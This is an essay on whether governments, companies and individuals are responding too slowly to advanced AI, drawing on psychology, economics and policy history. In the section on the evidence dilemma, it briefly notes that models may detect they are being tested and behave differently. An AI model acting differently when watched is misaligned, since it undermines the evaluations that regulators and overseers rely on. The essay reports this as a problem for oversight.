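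These pauses were real setbacks for companies in a race, and few people would have predicted them a year earlier. They were short or open-ended, and each company decided when to pause and when to resume. Nearly all followed an incident. A voluntary pause can limit the damage from a known problem, but it doesn't assure outsiders that a company will pause for a problem it hasn't noticed or doesn't want to disclose.

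In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Its earlier policy committed it to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would stop only if it also had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change makes sense if pausing would just let a less careful company overtake Anthropic. But the leading companies are usually close together, so Anthropic may rarely have such a lead.

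Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly in September that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across the world. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two need agreement from competitors, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

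On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it goes further on audits than any earlier joint promise the industry had made to American officials, and it could become a model for a law. Its value depends mostly on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish their findings.

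The public has little confidence in such promises. Three quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

### Public money and private money

In March, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion, up 77% on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

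Public bodies that study AI safety have far smaller budgets. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest, has had about £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million. The four companies' planned spending is about 8,000 times that, and the amount they added to their plans during the spring is over 800 times that. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million to set up an American counterpart to the institute.

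These ratios are striking but not very informative, because checking a product normally costs far less than making it. The companies' spending also pays for ordinary cloud computing, and they do their own safety research but don't publish comparable figures for it.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies are a better comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of about $940 million in 2024, more than ten times the British institute's. It oversees fewer than a hundred working power reactors, of types that engineers have understood for decades. The public budgets look much too small if advanced AI is as dangerous as nuclear power, but they might look generous if it is about as dangerous as ordinary software.

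### What interest rates suggest

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might show what people believe more reliably than an opinion poll. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). They argued that real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, should rise if people expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly.

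People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save, because they will have plenty later, and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they may not be alive to spend the money. Both expectations reduce saving and increase borrowing, so lenders can charge higher interest rates.

A standard formula from economics makes the argument precise:

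real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table uses illustrative figures, with γ equal to 1.

| What people expect | ρ | δ | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
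| AI speeds growth up | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| AI brings a risk of extinction | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Chow and colleagues concluded from the low long-term real interest rates at the time that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. If markets were wrong, investors who knew better could profit by betting against long-term bonds. A 30-year bond that pays everything at the end loses 58% of its value when its real rate rises from 2% to 5%.

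In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined yields on American bonds around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, this means investors came to expect less growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

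If each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was near, we would expect the opposite. But bond prices respond to news only when it differs from what investors expected, so an impressive model can still disappoint them. There were also few major releases in two years, and many other things affect bonds over several weeks. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push interest rates down even if they believed in rapid progress.

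Low interest rates are evidence against the view that transformative AI is almost certain to come soon, but they are hardly evidence against preparing for a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years is only about 0.35% a year, so it would add about a third of a percentage point to interest rates. Government deficits or a boom in building data centres could easily hide a change that small.

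A rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centres push rates up even if they expect nothing more than good sales.

### Too little by which standard?

The response to general-purpose AI has been quick compared with responses to earlier technologies. The first federal safety standards for American cars took effect in 1968, sixty years after the Ford Model T went on sale. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI took effect less than three years after ChatGPT came out.

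The response looks slow compared with the pace of AI. The EU postponed its first obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would increase sixteenfold in that time.

The response falls furthest short when judged by the standards of other dangerous industries, at least in the United States. A regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, but an American developer can release a new AI model, or use it internally, without any official's approval. Europe and China come closer, though Europe relies mostly on developers' own assessments and China's approval process focuses on content.

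Two thirds of Americans want more AI regulation than they have, which also suggests underreaction. But a government that followed the public's priorities would deal with the cost of living first.

More spending on testing and inspection is easy to justify on expected cost if it removes even a small part of the risk, but an indefinite pause would cost far more. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations and would judge governments by resilience instead. By that standard, governments have done too little, but a ban on superintelligence would be an overreaction.

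Even a large response may not reduce the risks of human-level machines. The ballot measures on data centres are the clearest victory so far for people who want to restrain AI, but they do little about those risks. A company that can't build in one county can build in another, or abroad, and the resulting model is no safer. Widespread bans might slow the growth of computing somewhat, but they would slow medical and scientific uses along with dangerous ones, and they could push data centres into countries with weaker oversight. The measures may work well as protection for local water supplies and electricity bills, which is probably why many people voted for them.

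## Why individuals may respond too late

Psychologists have found several reasons why people may be slow to respond to a growing danger. Most of their experiments were about money, epidemics or smoke, and only a few were about AI.

### Guessing in straight lines

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975. In one of their tasks, people saw a pollution index rise over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and guessed its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half of that.

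Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people continued exponential series as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. A quantity that multiplies by 2.7 each year would then seem to grow by a factor of only about 1.2. People did much better with shrinking quantities in Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), although only about a quarter of those shown numbers rather than graphs answered correctly. People might therefore grasp AI progress better from the falling cost of a fixed ability than from a rising score.

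Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measure the bias with a formula. If a quantity grows at a constant rate i for T periods, they assume that a person expects it to reach

(1 + α × i)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

times its starting value. Here α is the person's accuracy. Someone with an α of 1 gets the right answer, (1 + i)^T. Someone with an α of 0 expects a straight line, 1 + i × T, because they forget that the added amount grows too.

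Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about investments. Participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend, but about a third still had an α of 0. The median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. Older and better-educated people did no better than others.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a country with 974 cases of a disease that grows by 26% a day. Someone who assumes linear growth adds 26% of 974, or about 253 cases, every day for 30 days and expects about 8,600 cases, when the true figure is about a million.

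| Accuracy (α) | Cases expected after 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 8,600 |
| 0.3 | 14,600 |
| 0.6 (Levy and Tasoff's median) | 78,000 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 million |

Schonger and Sele (2021) put this question to participants in *Intuition and exponential growth*. The median guess was 15,000, which corresponds to an α of about 0.3, and 90% of participants showed the bias. Another group was given the same growth rate, but described as cases doubling every three days. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% showed the bias. Logarithmic graphs, on which each doubling takes up the same height, can also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people who saw such graphs came close to the right answer for some kinds of growth.

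If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years (i = 1, T = 9). A person with an α of 0.6 would expect about 72-fold growth, and someone who extrapolates in a straight line would expect tenfold growth. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers.

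The bias seems to affect real decisions. Levy and Tasoff report that Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 and found that people who made larger errors on a question about interest rates had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, owned fewer shares and had less wealth. In Levy and Tasoff's own sample, an α of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55–90% more savings, after adjusting for income, education and age. These are correlations, and people with savings may learn about compound interest by watching their savings grow.

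*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested whether correcting this misperception changes opinions about policy. Its three online studies took place in the United States in the second half of March 2020, when Covid cases were doubling every three days. In one study, people estimated the number of cases on each of five recent days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

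In another study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Those who worked it out in three-day steps gave estimates 173% higher than those who guessed in one go. They were also more supportive of social distancing (p = 0.024). In a separate study, a three-sentence warning about the mistake increased support (p = 0.019). Both effects on support were statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so. Lammers and colleagues suggest that news from other countries may have made people readier to understand, but no country has human-level AI for others to learn from.

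Meikle and Bonner, in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, applied the idea to AI in two experiments with several hundred Americans. They found that people tend to underestimate AI's abilities because of exponential growth bias, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024). They also found motivated disbelief, the rejection of a conclusion because it is unwelcome. Participants resisted the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves. Meikle thinks most people don't want AI to be smarter than humans, so they decide it won't happen.

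Meikle illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times, which he says comes to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much, so his error also illustrates the bias.

This bias is harder to test on AI than on compound interest, because a savings account's future balance can be calculated, but nobody knows what AI will be able to do in twenty years. A low guess about AI might come from poor arithmetic or from a reasonable expectation that growth will slow.

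### Waiting for somebody else

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who were alone, but by only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each person had acted independently and had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in over 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25^3). But someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, and only one of the 24 people did so within the first four minutes.

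According to a passage quoted by Katja Grace (2021), those who stayed in the room said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the others.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, sees that they look calm too, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

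Later research supports the bystander effect but also shows its limits. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with over 7,700 participants and found that the effect was weaker when an emergency was clearly dangerous. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

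Warnings about AI are more like the ambiguous smoke in the experiment than like a fight, which is obvious. But people have had years to discuss these warnings, not a few minutes in a silent room, so the experiment is an analogy for the response to AI rather than direct evidence about it.

### Will there be a fire alarm?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain why so few people were working on the dangers of AI. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event would make it socially safe in this way to react to human-level AI, and that people would still be able to dispute every sign of it until such a system was running.

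Yudkowsky thought that a breakthrough looks equally distant to most people whether it is two years away or fifty. His evidence included inventors who failed to foresee their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples to make his point, and he admitted that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right.

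Even a perfect forecaster can respond too late. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, whatever happened before. The expected wait is 1 / 0.05, or 20 years, and it stays at 20 years until the breakthrough happens. Someone who waits for the forecast to shorten will get no warning. But if human-level AI comes through a steady trend, like the one in METR's time horizons, the forecast should shorten as the trend continues.

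Yudkowsky also proposed a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within a certain number of years should imagine that everyone else agrees with that estimate and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, the person's hesitation has more to do with other people's opinions than with uncertainty about when AI will reach human level.

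Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she thinks fire alarms are a poor model even of how people respond to fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed put while an alarm rang. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and responded readily when someone in a vest told them to go. Grace thinks alarms help in partial ways, such as waking people up, giving them a respectable reason to look around, or showing that somebody in authority expects them to leave.

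In her view, concern usually builds step by step. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and everyone who takes the danger seriously makes it easier for the next person to do so. Concern about damage to the ozone layer began with a few people, and several countries banned the gases responsible after a scientific report in 1976. A few scientists were also the first to worry about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Their concern led to a conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them until the end.

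These examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they will act in time. Grace also mentions Covid, which had spread across much of the world before most governments took strong measures.

The public reaction of autumn 2026 counts against part of Yudkowsky's argument. Voters, senators from both parties and the heads of leading AI companies could express alarm publicly with much less risk of looking foolish than in 2017. Concern had also grown roughly as Grace described. After the Hugging Face break-in, employees of AI companies gave warnings, and then their bosses called for a slower pace.

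So far, Yudkowsky has been right that no sign would settle the matter. President Trump dismissed the danger, and experts' forecasts for human-level AI still differed by decades. Yudkowsky also allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before human-level AI arrived, and that people might then feel able to speak. He can say this happened in 2026 if human-level AI arrives soon. Otherwise, he was wrong to think that alarm would stay embarrassing until the last moment.

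### Slow change and moving standards

People also notice sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. In 2025 Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this with climate data. Some participants saw gradually rising temperatures, while others saw whether a lake had frozen each winter, with both sets of data reflecting the same warming. Those who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change about 0.4 standard deviations higher, apparently because the either/or format made the change look sudden.

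News about AI includes both gradual trends, such as the small rise in METR's time horizon with each new model, and distinct events, such as an AI winning a mathematics gold medal. If the climate result also applies to AI, people will react more to medals and break-ins than to the trend behind them. Concern rose sharply after ChatGPT came out and then stayed level for three years, which is consistent with this. But the same effect could make people overreact to a dramatic event that changes little.

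People may also discount a milestone once AI has passed it, deciding that it never required real intelligence. Altman complained about this habit in 2015. In 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found some experimental evidence of a related tendency. People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities, such as morality and personality, as more essential to being human.

Yudkowsky thinks it is partly justified to think less of a milestone once machines reach it, because the first impressive tasks machines master are likely to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. He counted chess among these tasks, but was more impressed when the program AlphaGo mastered Go with methods that seemed more general.

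### Large numbers and false alarms

People's concern rarely grows in proportion to the size of a disaster. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The survey described each number as a small percentage of the bird population, which may have made the numbers seem alike.

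*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) found that people have similar trouble with public spending. They took more account of differences between budgets when the researchers converted the huge sums into smaller numbers. Neither study was about AI, but people might react to a disaster that kills everybody in much the same way as to one that kills 100 million people. Much of the case for costly precautions depends on the difference between the two.

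False alarms can make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths.

AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember this may take the company's later warnings less seriously.

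If five separate warnings each concern a 10% risk, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five harms occurs, even if every warning was justified. The public might then ignore a sixth warning that deserves as much attention as the first.

### When doubt is reasonable

These findings don't justify dismissing people who doubt that human-level AI is near. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* describes people's repeated underestimates of AI progress as "exponential blindness", which may be true of some people. But superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and they are unlikely to have been confused by compound growth.

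Nothing physical grows exponentially forever, and growth that will soon level off can look exponential at first. Some participants in the 1975 experiment may have guessed low because they were thinking about real pollution, which could hardly keep multiplying by 2.7 every year. Similarly, someone who expects chips, money or data to run short has a reason to expect slower progress in AI.

Many disagreements about AI concern its effects rather than the speed of its progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do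 to the economy, so teaching them about compound growth would not settle the disagreement.

Psychologists have also disagreed about how biased people are. The Association for Psychological Science says that an earlier research programme found people's judgements fairly close to what statistical models recommend. In the 1970s, another programme began to find many systematic errors. Both relied on experiments, so how biased people appear may depend partly on how researchers test them.

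Grace raises a similar doubt about the smoke experiment. Groups and individuals behaved differently, but the groups were not necessarily the ones making a mistake. People on their own may be too easily frightened, and there was no fire. Someone who doubts the dangers of AI for a bad reason, such as finding them unpleasant to think about, may still be right.

### Biases that cause overreaction

Unfamiliar risks frighten people more than familiar ones, especially if they seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. In research that Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Advanced AI shares these features, so people may fear it more than the evidence justifies. However, the experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, which are a poor guide to the risk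 of a technology whose worst possible accident hasn't happened.

Strong emotions can also make people neglect probability. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction might therefore feel much like a one-in-ten chance, although the two justify very different precautions.

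Exaggerated fear can cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year. Fear of AI could do similar harm if it led hospitals to reject software that would find diseases their doctors miss.

Social pressure can also make people more cautious than they want to be. Grace asked her Twitter followers whether they were more often afraid of being judged for taking a precaution or for not taking one. The second answer was less common, but a fair number chose it. In a group where everyone else expects AI to end in disaster, a person who doubts it risks looking foolish.

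## Why institutions may respond too late

A government could respond to AI too late even if all its ministers understood compound growth and felt no embarrassment about raising the alarm. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, by New York Times reporters Satariano and Kang, described in September 2026 how governments were struggling to keep up. It drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. According to The Indian Express, which reprinted the article, the causes included national politics, a lack of technical knowledge, divisions between countries and the fear of losing a race.

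### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology.

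AI could become entrenched unusually fast. Electricity took decades to reach most households, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Some decisions about AI are also irreversible, such as releasing a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

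Governments can sometimes overcome the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Governments did well when a new technology posed familiar harms, such as a novel engine that emitted known gases. They also did well with nuclear reactors and airliners, because competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. Dangers that arise from research itself were another success. Even in the easy cases, though, regulation often came late. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made manufacturers reduce emissions.

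Institutions can catch up later only if people can survive or repair the damage done in the meantime. General-purpose AI also fits the article's description of a hard case, a technology with broad, loosely defined abilities whose harms depend on how people use it. But it resembles the cases that went well in that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and some of the worst accidents could happen during research, before release.

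Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct, and to keep alternatives available. Genus and Stirling explain that many small units leave more options open than a few large ones that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure. Applying this advice to the most capable AI would mean having more developers, which would make society less dependent on any one of them but give regulators more companies to watch.

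### Evidence that comes late

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a closely related problem, the evidence dilemma. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The UN panel described the same dilemma in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

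A regulator could wait three years for more evidence and still not know how a model behaves outside tests. Models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

The United Nations panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends testing AI in realistic working environments, examining what happens inside models, and monitoring them after release. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the panel's warnings more credible but also delays them.

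### What a three-year law costs

According to the UN panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace held during the three years a law spends in preparation, the length would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and 512-fold at the faster one. To finish before it had grown tenfold, legislators would have about 23 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one.

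METR's time horizons provide a rough check. The time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 270 times as long as the one for GPT-4 three years earlier, though the Mythos Preview estimate is very uncertain.

The European Union's AI Act has taken well over three years. The table shows how much a quantity that doubles every seven months would have grown by each stage, if the trend continues to 2028.

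| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since proposal | Growth since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes it | April 2021 | 0 | None |
| It enters into force | August 2024 | 40 | 53-fold |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 52 | 170-fold |
| Original date for most high-risk duties | August 2026 | 64 | 570-fold |
| First postponed high-risk duties begin | December 2027 | 80 | 2,800-fold |
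| Remaining high-risk duties begin | August 2028 | 88 | 6,100-fold |

A 500-fold increase in a metric does not imply a 500-fold increase in harm, because harm also depends on how many people use a system, what they want from it, and how well others can defend themselves. It also often depends on whether the system's abilities cross a threshold. Suppose a cyberattack would take an expert 40 hours. An AI whose time horizon rises from six minutes to ten hours has improved 100-fold but would still probably fail at the attack. A further fourfold improvement would give it an even chance of succeeding.

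Some laws also go out of date faster than others. A duty to report accidents is just as useful when AIs can work for a day at a time as when they can work for only a minute, but a list of dangerous abilities may soon be incomplete.

### Why rivals hurry

Competition can lead both sides to rush even if both would prefer to be careful. For example, two developers, A and B, might compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each can expect half of it. If only one rushes, it can expect 80 and the other 20. If one or both rush, there is a 10% chance of an accident that hurts them equally. The table shows A's expected result, minus a tenth of the accident's cost if anyone rushes.

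| Who rushes | A's result if an accident costs each 100 | A's result if an accident costs each 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 70 | 40 |
| Only B | 10 | −20 |
| Both | 40 | 10 |

When an accident costs 100, A does better by rushing, whether or not B is careful. It gets 70 rather than 50 if B is careful, and 40 rather than 10 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both rush and get 40 each, although each would get 50 if both were careful. A promise to be careful would not help by itself, because each developer would gain by breaking it. A fine of more than 30 for rushing would make caution the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does.

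When an accident causes a loss of 400, A does best to copy B. If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and only 40 by rushing. If B rushes, the danger exists anyway, so A might as well rush too. Both developers would keep a promise to be careful if each could check that the other was keeping it. In this example, copying B becomes A's best choice once the loss from an accident exceeds 300.

Politicians often argue as if the rival is certain to rush. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had said much the same about a pause in building data centres, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). This concern is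 a reason not to stop alone in either version of the game, but it isn't a reason to reject a verifiable agreement to slow down together.

It is hard to tell which version is closer to reality. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, which suggests that they would be careful if others were, though supporting a proposal is easy. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in September but did not agree on safety protocols.

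The game also leaves out much about real developers, who compete repeatedly and can punish a broken promise. A developer with a long lead also has time to be careful. Countries that are behind face a different problem. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if America and China had all the leading companies, Europe might have the world's best regulations but "won't be regulating anything".

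### Lobbying and expertise

The costs of a safety rule usually fall on a few companies, while its benefits are spread over millions of people. Suppose a rule costs five companies $200 million each and is worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The total benefit is $3.4 billion, more than three times the $1 billion cost. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will campaign for $10. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones.

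Entrenchment makes lobbying more valuable. Companies naturally hope to sell technologies that are hard to dislodge, the kind Collingridge worried about. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, one speaker described American AI exports as a race and said that whoever got there first "will be difficult to supplant", according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte began drafting their AI safety bill after Anthropic warned in April 2026 about the abilities of its Mythos model. Five months later, Satariano and Kang reported that no vote was expected soon. Companies had lobbied intensely, and the sponsors had revised the bill several times. But some members also wanted to wait for the elections, and others were reluctant to oppose Trump, so it is unclear from this how much lobbying contributed to the delay.

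By then the heads of several AI companies were asking for regulation. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry do this. But the cigarette company Philip Morris supported federal tobacco regulation in 2009, and its rivals complained that the law would protect the market leader. A company can want regulation and still lobby hard over the details. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that in June, AI companies were growing impatient for a federal law because states were passing their own.

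Even without lobbying, legislatures would need people who understand AI. The UN panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with rapid change and adapt their rules. The EU has more legal power over AI developers than most governments, but its AI safety unit had only about 40 people in September 2026. The EU appointed a scientific panel to advise on the most advanced models in June 2026, nearly two years after the AI Act entered into force. It also proposed more resources to address slow enforcement, but providing them required new legislation.

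### Delay as a choice

Underreaction can result from ignorance or a shortage of staff. Moshe Maor, who defined policy underreaction in 2014, has argued in later work that it can also be deliberate. A politician may understand a risk but expect that acting now would lose votes, cause panic, or attract blame if the policy failed.

Semafor reported that many Democrats preferred to postpone AI legislation until after the November 2026 elections, when they might get more of the credit. Politicians could delay for that reason even if they judged the risk correctly. Trump has dismissed the danger as a hoax, but outsiders can't tell whether he underestimates the risk or finds it convenient to deny it.

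Better evidence can correct a mistaken estimate of risk, but it does little to persuade someone who accepts the estimate and still prefers to wait. Voters or courts would have to penalize that person for waiting.

Some of the delay has little to do with AI. According to MeriTalk, Representative Don Beyer listed climate change, immigration, Social Security and the national debt as problems Congress could not solve, and asked why it should do any better with AI. If Congress is slow on most hard problems, its slowness on AI does not show that it underestimates AI in particular, although delay is more dangerous when a risk grows quickly.

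### Waiting for a shock

Political scientists have a theory of why governments do little for years and then act suddenly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that politicians can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most policies to small groups of officials, specialists and companies, who make minor adjustments. When an issue finally attracts wide attention, new people get involved and policy may change a lot at once. Jones and Baumgartner later found this pattern in American budgets, which had more tiny changes and more very large ones than a normal distribution would produce.

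In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what sets off such bursts. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm, and that policymakers and the public learn about at virtually the same time. Congress, for example, had argued about oil-spill laws for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. It then passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. Birkland also found that some disasters change little, especially if no organised group is ready to argue for a new policy.

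Senator Warner similarly said of Congress in September 2026, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". In July he had proposed mandatory government testing of advanced models and warned against recognising a threat but failing to act "until after a crisis" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was a focusing event of this kind. New bills and voluntary promises followed, but no federal testing law had passed by December. Five months is a short time for Congress, so this doesn't refute the theory. A law that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act would pass in December 2027. By then, a time horizon that doubled every four months would be 19 times as long as it was at the break-in.

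Relying on shocks is safe only if the first one is small enough to recover from. Shocks can also make governments prepare for a repeat of the last accident. After the break-in, legislators proposed ways to shut down AI systems. Shutting down a system would do little to stop someone who had already used it to design a virus.

### How earlier warnings fared

The table compares five well-known warnings with the first major binding rules. The choice of dates is debatable in most cases.

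| Danger | Warning | Binding action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 1939: Leo Szilard urges physicists to keep results secret | 1946: US Atomic Energy Act | 7 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973: biologists ask for a study of the risks | 1976: US rules for federally funded research | 3 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their theory | 1978: US ban on most uses in aerosols | 4 years |
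| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: Wuhan reports a cluster of pneumonia | 23 January 2020: Wuhan lockdown; 26 March: UK lockdown law | 3 weeks; 12 weeks |
| Year-2000 computer problem | 1993: Peter de Jager publishes *Doomsday 2000* | 1998: US presidential order to federal agencies | 5 years |

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and gave a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he failed to persuade a French group to withhold its results. He then helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The American government eventually responded by building one first. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970.

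A warning can therefore encourage what it warns about. AI may be a similar case, since Altman helped found OpenAI the same year he published his warning about superintelligence.

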